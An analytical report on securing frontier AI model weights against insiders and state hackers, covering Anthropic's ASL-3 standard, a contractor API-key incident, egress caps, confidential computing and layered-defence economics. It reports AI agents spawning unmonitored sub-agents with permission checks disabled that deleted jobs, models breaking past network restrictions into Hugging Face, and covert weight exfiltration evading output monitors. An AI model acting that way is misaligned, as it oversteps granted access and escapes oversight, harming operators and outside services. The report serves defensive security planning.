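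Anthropic's 2024 plans added fake model weights as bait. No employee has a reason to open them during normal work, so trying to open them is a much clearer warning than an unusually large download, which could be part of an experiment.

These programmes need investigators and analysts, and they can damage trust if employees feel treated as suspects. The evidence for these programmes is thin. RAND's experts agree that insiders are a serious risk, but that doesn't show how many thefts a programme prevents. Insider theft is too rare, and too often hidden, for a single lab to measure a programme's effect from its own records.

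AI agents complicate the count of insiders, because an agent that works with an employee's permissions can reach whatever the employee can. In an incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, so the company found out only through the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

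A lab that limits access to 30 people also has to check what those people's AI agents can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats AI systems as possible insiders. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard combines many of these controls. The company activated it as a precaution in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

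Besides two-person authorisation and allowlisting, Anthropic describes a preliminary egress limit, central logging with automatic alerts, and stricter rules for changing sensitive code. Some changes need extra reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody else can submit code in their name. The company uses Claude to help with routine reviews and believes these rules do not slow engineering significantly. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its employees, at the low end of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need.

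The standard covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and states that specifically target Anthropic. It covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

"Basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's access, whatever their skill. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A careless engineer who can request access would therefore count as sophisticated, but a brilliant hacker in the finance department would not. Excluding sophisticated insiders leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights.

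Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated the standard. The newsletter ailabwatch objects that the new wording probably covers many employees. Many outside attackers can hack an employee, so a lab vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those attackers. ailabwatch also suspects that Anthropic changed the rule because it could not meet the old one in time, but offers no direct evidence.

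Anthropic defends the change by pointing to the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. In the weapons scenario, large numbers of people use a model without safeguards. The company thinks this is more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft of the model's weights, and that the few employees who could steal them add little to the risk. In the other scenario, AI systems sabotage the company from within, which generally requires no theft.

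That defence is reasonable about how often theft might happen but weaker about the consequences. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. The argument also concerns catastrophic harm to the public, so a lab that wants to protect its commercial lead has to count these employees as possible thieves whatever its safety policy covers.

Anthropic does not promise that its controls will stop insiders who can request access to the weights, although its two-person rule applies to them. It includes many of RAND's SL3 controls but does not aim to meet all of SL3, which requires protection against insiders with access.

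Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, no longer defines future safety levels by lists of required controls, but the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger protection once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, so that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including a company's chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally.

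ai.rud.is reports that in August 2026 the company still used the narrower scope, which excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new chains of zero-days. The company listed ten weight-security controls but redacted caveats on six, without saying which six. Outsiders can therefore see which controls are listed, but not how completely they work. Thezvi (2026), commenting on the same disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that weight security had not moved beyond ASL-3 while the models had become more capable.

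### The April 2026 vendor incident

Labs hire outside companies to supply people who write, label and rate training examples. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at several of these vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026.

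The access path was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks.

The incident shows why it is useful to let people use a model without giving them access to its weights. Anthropic could cancel the stolen key that let the contractors ask the model questions, but it could not have cancelled a stolen copy of the weights. The contractors don't appear to have been after the weights, so the incident provides little evidence of how well the defences would have held up against someone trying to steal them.

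Detection worked much worse than the response. The response took ninety minutes, less than half a percent of the two weeks during which Mythos Preview was exposed, so a faster one would have made almost no difference. Keys that expire quickly, work only from approved machines and give access only to the models a contractor needs could have reduced the exposure much more. Alerts for unusual use might have revealed the exposure without an outside tip.

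The vendors' staff checks were weak as well. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. During the same period, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters on the platforms' traffic and the record of what those filters would have flagged. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

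RAND asks labs to review suppliers' security at SL2 and, at SL3, to ensure that it is comparable to their own. ASL-3 also requires equivalent controls from outside partners that host Anthropic's models. The incident shows that a lab can have such rules and still overlook a group of suppliers. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that run pre-release models without cyber safeguards, though after different incidents.

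### Which controls to buy first

Rough arithmetic suggests that the purchase price will rarely be the deciding factor at these levels. Two hardware keys for each of 2,000 employees, at an assumed $50 a key, cost $200,000. The hypothetical lab in the previous section expected to lose $400 million a year to OC3. If stolen logins caused a fifth of that loss and keys prevented nine tenths of those thefts, the keys would save $72 million a year. They would pay for themselves within a year even if the estimated saving were 300 times too high.

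An insider programme with 20 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, and would pay for itself if it reduced the same loss by 2%. A reduction of that size seems plausible, but the evidence is too weak to confirm it.

Lost time can cost more than either. At a lab with a $2 billion payroll, a control that takes five minutes from everyone's working day costs about $20 million a year. A lab should therefore put the slowest controls only around the people and systems that can reach the weights, and choose controls that everyone else will barely notice.

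The best controls to start with are hardware keys and fast patching, which stop common attacks at a modest cost, and central storage, which makes the later controls possible. Narrow interfaces and two-person authorisation come next, because they limit what a hacked or dishonest employee can do. The cost ratings in the table are judgements of each control's cost relative to the others listed.

| Control | Tiers affected | Relative cost | Strength of evidence |
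|---|---|---|---|
| Managed platforms and standard security products | OC1–OC2 | Low | Moderate: strong expert agreement |
| Hardware security keys | OC1–OC3, mainly outsiders | Low | Strong: measured against real attacks on Google accounts |
| Fast patching | OC1–OC3 | Medium: testing and restarts | Moderate: known breaches and claims data |
| Phishing training | OC1–OC3, outsiders only | Low to medium: everyone's time | Strong evidence that the effect is small |
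| Software allowlisting | OC1–OC3 | Medium: waiting for approvals | Limited: industry experience |
| Central weight storage | OC2–OC3 | Medium: moving work and removing copies | Moderate: expert agreement |
| Fewer people with direct access | OC3 | Low with good interfaces, otherwise high | Limited: experts disagree about how far to go |
| Two-person authorisation | OC3 | Low to medium: waiting for approvers | Limited: sound reasoning, no measured effect |
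| Narrow interfaces to the weights | OC3 | Medium to high: engineering time | Limited: expert judgement |
| Insider programme | OC3 | Medium to high: staff and trust | Weak: expert judgement, no measured effect |
| Supplier controls | OC2–OC3 | Medium: reviews and restricted keys | Limited: individual incidents |

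## Controls against state hackers

The leading labs have not finished building the defences that SL3 requires. In December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputes how the assessments were characterised and says RAND made them without access to its internal systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both labs below SL3.

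The controls up to SL3 rely mostly on software behaving as intended. RAND expects state agencies to hold large numbers of zero-days, so a lab at SL4 has to assume that they can take over an ordinary computer and switch off the limits its software enforces. The lab therefore enforces its most important limits in hardware, for example with a low-capacity cable, because an attacker can't increase the cable's capacity remotely. Securing staff, suppliers and buildings also matters more, because an agency that can't get in over the network can recruit an engineer or tamper with a shipment of servers.

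Software limits can fail even when no state is involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got past network restrictions and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company later raised the number of compromised services to four. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), security experts say that tests of such models may need a network with no outside connection.

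RAND also asks for more independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 30% chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating them all would be 0.8% with four layers and less than 0.01% with eight. But if there were a 5% chance that a single flaw opened every layer at once, the total risk would be at least 5% however many layers the lab added. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for SL5, want two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between buildings.

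### Egress limits

RAND's output cap applies to only some of the interfaces that researchers use at SL3, but to every continuous connection out of the protected system at SL4. RAND suggests limiting total yearly output to about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says that setting the limit accurately needs more research.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The 5% cap allows 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 13 kilobits per second.

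A thief may not need the whole file, because models often still work well when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to set the cap as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

| Outgoing capacity | Time for the full 1 TB | Time for a 100 GB version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
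| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 13 kilobits per second (50 GB a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

A state might still find a two-year theft worthwhile, so a cautious lab would take 5% of the smaller figure, or 5 gigabytes a year. At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network. For this model, that limit is twelve times the SL4 example, but it includes data on disks and paper, and several people have to approve each transfer.

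The cap also has to cover the checkpoints a lab saves during training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is both a recovery tool and a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards don't adequately cover it.

### When the legitimate traffic is larger than the model

At roughly four bytes per token, a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4 terabytes of legitimate text in that time, four times the size of the example model. It would reach a cap of 50 gigabytes a year in 18 minutes. A cap therefore works only where traffic is limited, as it can be for storage and research systems, or where the lab can check the form of outgoing data.

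*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to check whether a compromised server is hiding stolen model weights in its responses. A language model picks its words partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A trusted server can rerun a response with the same seed and should get almost the same words. To hide data in a response, the compromised server has to change some of those words. Small numerical differences between honest runs still leave some room for hiding data, which the paper reports cutting to less than 0.5% with a 30-billion-parameter model.

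For a 1-terabyte model with 1 terabyte of traffic a day, this check would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. With 4 terabytes of traffic a day and the same leak rate, the theft would take about 50 days, or 5 days for the 100-gigabyte version. The check is a large improvement, but a busy service would need a stricter one or other controls as well.

The check also has to run for months without overwhelming the security team with false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a running score that staff can check after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level they choose. In tests on four models, the method quickly detected attackers who did not know the seed, but some who knew it and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for at least 250 responses. At three hundredths of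 a bit per token and a trillion tokens a day, an attacker could leak the full terabyte in about nine months if the leak were never detected, and a password or a few lines of secret code almost immediately.

A lab can also reduce the traffic leaving the model's servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes keeping the language model on separate servers from those that combine text with other media and send the final reply. The connection from the model's servers then carries only the model's own output, so the lab can set a much lower cap on outgoing data.

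### The dispute over rate limits

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether these caps are useful or mainly a burden on legitimate work, perhaps partly because they were picturing different systems.

The case for capping output is strong for research systems. RAND gives the example of an approved researcher with a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, which is about 250 million tokens of text, far more than anyone could read. Thiergart and colleagues value a physical cap because it limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. They suggest saving capacity by summarising results before sending them out and by moving data-heavy work inside the protected area.

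The opponents' objection to a simple cap holds for large public services. Even in research, RAND acknowledges, popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so a lab would have to rebuild them or move them inside. RAND also warns that caps may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly state the same assumption, that the model must be much larger than the output the lab needs to send.

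The hardware for a bandwidth cap costs little compared with redesigning systems around it. The technique was still at an early stage in 2026. Anthropic calls its limit preliminary, and the draft standard lists the bandwidth thresholds among its *Open Questions*.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

An egress limit only slows down a thief who is already inside, while confidential computing can stop that thief from reading the weights. RAND sets three conditions for using it this way:

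- The hardware must resist physical attacks.
- The key to the weights must be created inside the protected hardware and never leave it.
- The hardware must run only approved, audited code that can output nothing but the model's response.

Without the last condition, the protected program could simply print the weights.

The overhead of confidential mode depends on the workload. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 1 to 3% for running models and 10 to 13% for training, with no increase in energy use and almost no loss of memory. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 chip that kept swapping models in and out of memory. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41% (throughput was 45 to 70% higher without it), mainly because the system had to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports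 that overhead on the newer H200 is high for small inputs and batches but shrinks as they grow. A lab can therefore limit the overhead by keeping one model loaded and processing many requests together.

Confidential mode also disables detailed performance tracing and fine-grained timers on the chip, because they could leak protected information. Engineers who need these tools have to tune their software on an unprotected machine, without the real weights.

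In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. By 2026 labs could buy it and run it at a modest cost, but the protection itself was still incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues list several gaps in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips:

- The chip relies on a protected area in the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so it doesn't control either by itself.
- Commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist.
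- Nothing prevents someone from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) adds that joining the processor and the AI chip into one protected system gives attackers more places to attack. The low overheads are not evidence against these concerns, because Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

Confidential computing is most useful against a compromised host or a dishonest cloud operator, which makes it valuable in rented data centres. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door in such a data centre. Confidential computing is least useful against a spy who can open the server, so it doesn't remove the need for a separate room.

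### Isolated networks

At SL4 a lab can still serve customers over the internet, but every connection to the weights has to pass through simple, specialised hardware that accepts requests for answers and can't run arbitrary programs. RAND also requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code around the weights, so a thief who takes over several employees' accounts overnight can't approve a malicious change before other staff see it. This rule slows releases but has almost no other drawback.

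SL5 normally means keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues would divide that network in two. Small "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only tested, signed code. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside them. A larger surrounding network, also cut off from the internet, would let researchers and AI models run experiments more freely.

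As an alternative for use in products, RAND proposes sealed devices that hold the weights and answer requests but have no function for copying the weights out. Companies already protect the internet's most sensitive encryption keys in a similar way. RAND considers these devices far more robust than the other approaches it describes, but in 2024 it knew of no working version for AI models.

The main drawback of isolation is that it slows work. Staff have to bring in every update and dataset through a controlled process. At SL5 they also can't plug in an outside device to fix a failure, even if the service is down. In *Security*, a talk about the SL5 task force, Thiergart (2025) left open whether a lab could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. RAND's later design for a secure data centre suggests that it could, within narrow limits.

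Isolation also can't fully protect a lab, because the lab still has to bring in data and code. Poisoned training data could sabotage a model, and malicious code could attack the systems inside. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area for automatic screening, with people reviewing anything flagged, but they concede that the best available methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

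### Suppliers

A state can tamper with equipment before the lab switches it on. RAND therefore recommends that labs at SL4 use only hardware whose code has passed an audit. In 2024 it called network cards and AI chips a particularly large gap. At SL5, it recommends that labs write their own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency. Thiergart and colleagues add physical inspection of critical parts, including X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

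The software rules would be expensive, though RAND gives no dollar figure. It expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code. A lab would have to put very significant effort into securing them or building replacements.

Labs also have little bargaining power. FAI notes that only a few companies make the key hardware, so a buyer can't easily switch to a more secure supplier. An AI cluster contains many other parts that run their own code, such as switches and the small controllers that manage each server. An attacker who takes over the management system can reach much of the cluster. Inspection may find an added component, but it can't prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. These controls are the least mature of the group, apart from basic steps such as keeping an inventory of suppliers and isolating the management network.

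### Staff

By SL3, a lab checks the background of every employee, and every six months it does further screening of those who have access to the weights. At SL4, people with direct access go through a programme that RAND compares to the US military's programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The lab's programme includes some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, and senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection so that a foreign agency can't easily threaten or extort them.

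RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information out. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report concerns, but it is weaker evidence about trained spies, who are probably better at avoiding notice and less likely to be convicted.

Companies can't easily overcome the limits of private vetting by spending more. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five levels, with interviews of the employee and references at the top two. They call this the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, and ask whether it is enough. State laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor people.

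Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the industry, which employs many non-US citizens, and expects that dividing information as strictly as governments do would reduce productivity too much to be practical. These are informal judgements from working with labs, but they are consistent with Brundage's concern about excluding researchers a lab depends on.

The security team itself may cost less than expected. RAND asks for about 100 people at SL4. At SL3 it asks for two dozen or 5% of all employees, whichever is larger, so a lab with 2,000 employees would have 100 before it started on SL4. The new expense is scarce expertise, because RAND also asks for at least ten people with hands-on experience of state hacking operations, as well as specialists who can find new zero-days.

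### Guarded and shielded buildings

The physical measures at SL4 are mostly ordinary. RAND recommends guards on every route to the weights, a complete record of visitors, and a ban on phones and storage devices nearby. The equipment should not be visible through a window or stand against a thin shared wall. The device ban also helps prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, which egress limits can't stop.

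At SL5 the building must also block signals. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and its power use varies as it works, and a skilled agency may be able to recover information from either. Thiergart and colleagues base their design on US government facilities for secret intelligence. A continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling surrounds each protected area, with radio shielding and separate power conditioning. People enter through two interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes, or within 15 if the sensitive material is locked away.

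Governments have long used rooms like this, so the basic methods are mature, but their application to large AI data centres is not. The *Open Questions* include how much shielding the equipment racks need and whether a company's certification of its own building provides meaningful assurance. FAI finds that ordinary data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade engineers to move to a remote desert site, so the draft standard allows distant offices if each one meets the same building rules.

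### What SL4 and SL5 might cost

RAND describes SL4 mostly in terms of rules and staff rather than prices, but a rough estimate can still show which items would cost the most. Suppose the hypothetical lab with a $5 billion computing bill spends half of it on training and half on running models. Asad and Grunseid's results imply that confidential computing would cost the lab $25 million to $75 million a year for running models and $250 million to $325 million for training. Ten guard posts staffed around the clock would need about 50 people, who would cost $6 million a year at an assumed $120,000 each.

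The training overhead therefore costs far more than the guards' pay, and it could cost even more for a run across many machines. The estimate leaves out new buildings, rebuilt software and lost staff time, so it does not cover the full cost of SL4.

Nevo estimates that full-scale, government-owned facilities for SL5 would cost "tens of billions", which could mean anything from about $20 billion to $90 billion. The estimate has no breakdown and doesn't separate the extra cost of security from that of the chips, power and buildings that any large data centre needs. In a $30 billion programme, the security premium would be $3 billion if it were a tenth of the total and $15 billion if it were half. The estimate is too rough for a lab to use in setting a budget, but it does show that SL5 would cost too much for an ordinary security budget.

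Nevo recommends starting with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities. The pilots would run finished models but not train new ones, and could take in a model found after training to need emergency protection. They would also produce the first real cost data. Taxpayers might pay part of the cost. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

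### Ranking the controls

A lab can't measure how often each control stops state hackers, so the ranking below is a judgement about protection per dollar. It is based on how each control works, what it costs and how much experts agree about it. The ranking is for a lab that already meets SL3.

| Rank | Control | Relative cost | Maturity in 2026 | Confidence in the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware egress limits on storage and research systems | Low to medium: redesigned workflows | Early use | Fairly high, though experts disagree |
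| 2 | Guards, separate rooms and device bans | Low to medium | Mature | Fairly high |
| 3 | Confidential computing for running models | Low if well configured | Available, with gaps | Moderate: strong expert support |
| 4 | Checking the form of public output | Probably low | Research stage | Low: tested on small models |
| 5 | Deeper staff vetting | Medium to high | Partly mature | Low: little evidence of effect |
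| 6 | Confidential computing for training | High: 10 to 13% of throughput | Available, with gaps | Moderate |
| 7 | Strict limits on suppliers | High | Immature | Low |
| 8 | Complete isolation | Very high: slower work | Known methods, untested at this scale | Low: may protect more than anything above it |
| 9 | Shielded buildings | Very high | Known methods, untested at this scale | Moderate |

Egress limits come first because they work against both hackers and insiders and don't depend on anyone noticing the theft. Shielded buildings come last because they mainly block a few specialised attacks, which a state has little reason to use while easier routes exist. The order of controls 4 to 8 is much less certain. For example, a lab that runs its most sensitive model only for internal research would lose little by disconnecting it from the internet and could reasonably move isolation near the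 top, but a lab that earns most of its income from that model could not.

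## Diminishing returns against the strongest attackers

A lab that works down this ranking will eventually reach controls that reduce the risk of theft very little for their cost. Security spending has diminishing returns when each further dollar lowers the chance of theft by less than the dollar before it. If P(s) is the yearly probability of theft after the lab has spent s dollars, P falls more and more slowly as s grows. The marginal return is the amount P falls per extra dollar, multiplied by the loss a theft would cause.

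### Gradual returns or a threshold

Spending can also have a threshold, achieving little until a whole set of controls is in place. Suppose a thief knows five routes to the weights, each with a 40% chance of success, and picks one that is open. Closing each route costs the lab $10 million. After spending $40 million, the lab still faces a 40% chance of theft through the fifth route, and the last $10 million reduces it to zero. With diminishing returns, each $10 million might instead halve the chance, to 20% after the first payment and 1.25% after the fifth.

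A manager who judged each payment by its own result would cancel the threshold programme after the first payment, even though completing the programme would have given better protection. In Gordon and Loeb's economic model of security spending, a company's best choice can be to spend nothing on protecting an asset it is almost certain to lose.

Against states, early security spending seems to achieve little until it passes a threshold. An intelligence agency has many ordinary ways in, and if a lab closes only some of them, the agency can use the others. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", so its target for July 2027 is to make a strong majority of a long list of improvements across the company.

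A pure threshold is too strict, though, because closing one route still reduces risk somewhat. Real thieves don't know every open route, and their second choice usually takes longer or fails more often. Once a lab has closed the ordinary routes, only rare and difficult ones remain, and closing those reduces risk less. Against states, risk therefore most likely follows an S-curve, falling slowly at first, then steeply, then staying nearly flat for a long stretch.

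Thiergart estimates that most frontier labs are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced may have started on parts of SL4. If so, most labs are still on the first part of the curve, where progress against states is slow. The next control they buy may appear to do little against OC4 even if it works well against criminals. A lab that wants to stop states should therefore plan and test its controls as a package.

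### Layers and the failures they share

RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each has to hold on its own. Testers therefore attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, RAND treats the whole system as having failed, even if another layer would have stopped the thief.

The number of security layers needed rises with the number of zero-days and unexpected methods the attacker has. Two layers should withstand an occasional zero-day, while eight are meant for agencies that produce zero-days and unexpected methods at a high pace. Unlike an attacker with two zero-days, one with 50 has enough to switch off software monitoring and break through a modest number of layers.

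Suppose each layer stops half of the attempts that reach it, and there is a 5% chance that a single failure defeats all the layers at once. With n layers, an attempt succeeds with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes that the lab either has the shared flaw all year or doesn't have it at all, and that every attacker would find it.

| Layers | One attempt, no shared flaw | One attempt, 5% chance of a shared flaw | Ten attempts, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
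|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 29% | 95% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% | 75% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 5% | 9% |

With eight layers, the risk from a single attempt is close to the 5% floor that the shared flaw sets. A ninth layer would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while halving the chance of a shared flaw would lower it by 2.5 points.

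Against ten attempts, the second layer lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, the third by 20 and the fourth by 25. Each of these layers helps less than the one before against a single attempt, but against a patient agency the large reductions come only once several layers are in place. A lab that expects many attempts therefore has more reason to go from two layers to four than a lab that expects only one.

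Emergency access is one way that several layers of security can fail together. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers, a few people may have "break glass" access to all the encryption keys, for emergencies or legal requests. Some of the people with this access work in legal departments and know little about technology. RAND's SL5 rules remove this risk by allowing no way to recover a lost key, so a lab that loses a key also loses the data encrypted with it.

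Buying equipment from different suppliers helps too, but it may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance connection against a state.

### What one more attack costs a state

RAND warns that the price of breaking a system, which people often use to judge its strength, is misleading when the attacker is a state, because states reuse their tools. For example, an analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, but a state could use the same flaw against more than one target.

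Each use risks exposing the flaw. If replacing it costs $500,000 and the risk is 2% per use, one more use costs the agency $10,000 on average. A lab that counted the full $500,000 would overestimate the cost of the attack by a factor of fifty.

Agencies can often keep such flaws for a long time. RAND cites its own 2017 research, which found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it. Some states also get flaws with little effort. Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to report it to the state before they tell the software's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists.

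Detection matters because it makes each use more expensive for the agency. By the same calculation, if better monitoring raised the chance of exposure from 2% to 40%, each use would cost $200,000 on average.

### The argument that defence is futile

Brundage gives the name "security doomers" to people who think that protecting AI systems from the strongest states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Their argument has four premises:

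1. The strongest states can break into almost any organisation, because they have enormous resources and need only one success among many possible ways in. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant although Iran took its security very seriously.
2. Defences strong enough to stop such states would seriously slow a lab's research and products.
3. Competitors are only months behind, so a lab that slows down alone will lose its lead.
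4. A state that cannot steal the weights has other options, such as distillation (training a similar model on the first one's answers) or hiring people who know the lab's methods.

If all four are true, a lab would sacrifice its lead for protection that a top state could defeat or bypass.

Anthropic has used the third premise itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's rewritten safety policy, describes Anthropic's argument that if it slowed down to add protections while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might lead. Anthropic also expected that some later safeguards, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. That example concerns misuse of a model rather than theft of its weights, and Anthropic offered it as a reason for labs and governments to act together, not as a reason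 to give up.

Brundage accepts much of the argument but changes the goal. He would apply the strictest security only to the weights of a few models. Most of the damaging breaches people cite, he argues, came through flawed software or deceived employees. Few resembled a break-in to a deep vault, and he thinks labs can make weights more like the contents of a vault:

- Weights are bulky, so a lab can limit how fast they could leave the building.
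- Few people need direct access to the file.
- Security doesn't have to be perfect. Theft only has to cost much more than recreating the model.

Brundage argues that strong protection and heavy use can go together, citing the private keys that underpin secure connections on the internet. These keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people all over the world depend on them. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for AI labs, since a key is tiny and does one simple job, while weights have to run on many chips under constantly changing software.

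To make his point about cost exact, suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. A successful theft then costs c/p on average, which is more than the R dollars needed to recreate the model only if p is less than c/R. For a model that costs $1 billion to recreate, an OC4 operation with the full budget of $10 million would have to succeed less than 1% of the time for theft to be more expensive. If the agency already has its tools and the attempt costs only $2 million, the limit falls to 0.2%. For the same $2 million attempt on a $10 billion model, it is 0.02%.

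This test therefore gets harder to pass as models become more expensive and agencies reuse their tools. It also assumes that the state could recreate the model. A state without enough advanced chips may be unable to do so however much it spends, and one with enough would still have to wait for the training to finish. Brundage's first two points are stronger, because what they describe reduces a thief's chance of success whatever the alternative costs.

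He answers the second and third premises by proposing that labs and governments share the cost. Publicly funded, well-documented designs for secure interfaces, for example, could save each lab from building its own from scratch. The four premises show that a lab cannot buy certainty against a top state and that acting alone is expensive, but further spending could still reduce the chance of theft.

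### The experts' dispute over SL4 and SL5

Opinions among the experts RAND interviewed ranged from SL3 being enough against every attacker to no system being enough against OC5. Both extremes imply the same budget, because spending beyond SL3 is unnecessary if SL3 already stops states and useless if nothing can stop them. Only the views in between justify paying for SL4 or SL5 as a defence against the strongest attackers.

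A lab can allow for this disagreement by weighting each view in its estimates. The hypothetical lab expected two OC4 attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, and a loss of $500 million from each theft. Suppose it gives 20% weight to each extreme and 60% to the middle view, that a package of SL4 controls would cut the success rate to 5%. The package would save $150 million a year under the middle view, but $90 million when all three views are weighted.

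That is well below the $275 million to $400 million a year that confidential computing alone might cost this lab. The saving would cover the lower figure only if the loss from a theft exceeded about $1.5 billion. Doubt about whether the controls work reduces their expected value by 40%, so the size of the loss matters more here than the experts' dispute.

Public evidence is unlikely to settle that dispute soon, because most groups behind advanced, persistent attacks operate for years before anyone discovers them. RAND gives several reasons why its scores may underestimate the threat, including attack methods that defenders have not yet discovered. This makes it hard to accept that SL3 is enough. RAND also doubts that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. But it believes labs could develop the missing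 SL5 measures, probably with help from national security agencies, and it left out measures that would need novel research.

Once adding more of the existing controls brings little benefit, a lab can look for new kinds of protection. By April 2026, Anthropic had started two "moonshot" security research projects. They may be unlikely to succeed, but a new technique could reduce the risk that remains however many layers a lab adds.

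Help from outside the lab may also improve security more than another control would. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Deterrence can reduce the number of attempts, which a lab's own controls can do only to a limited extent.

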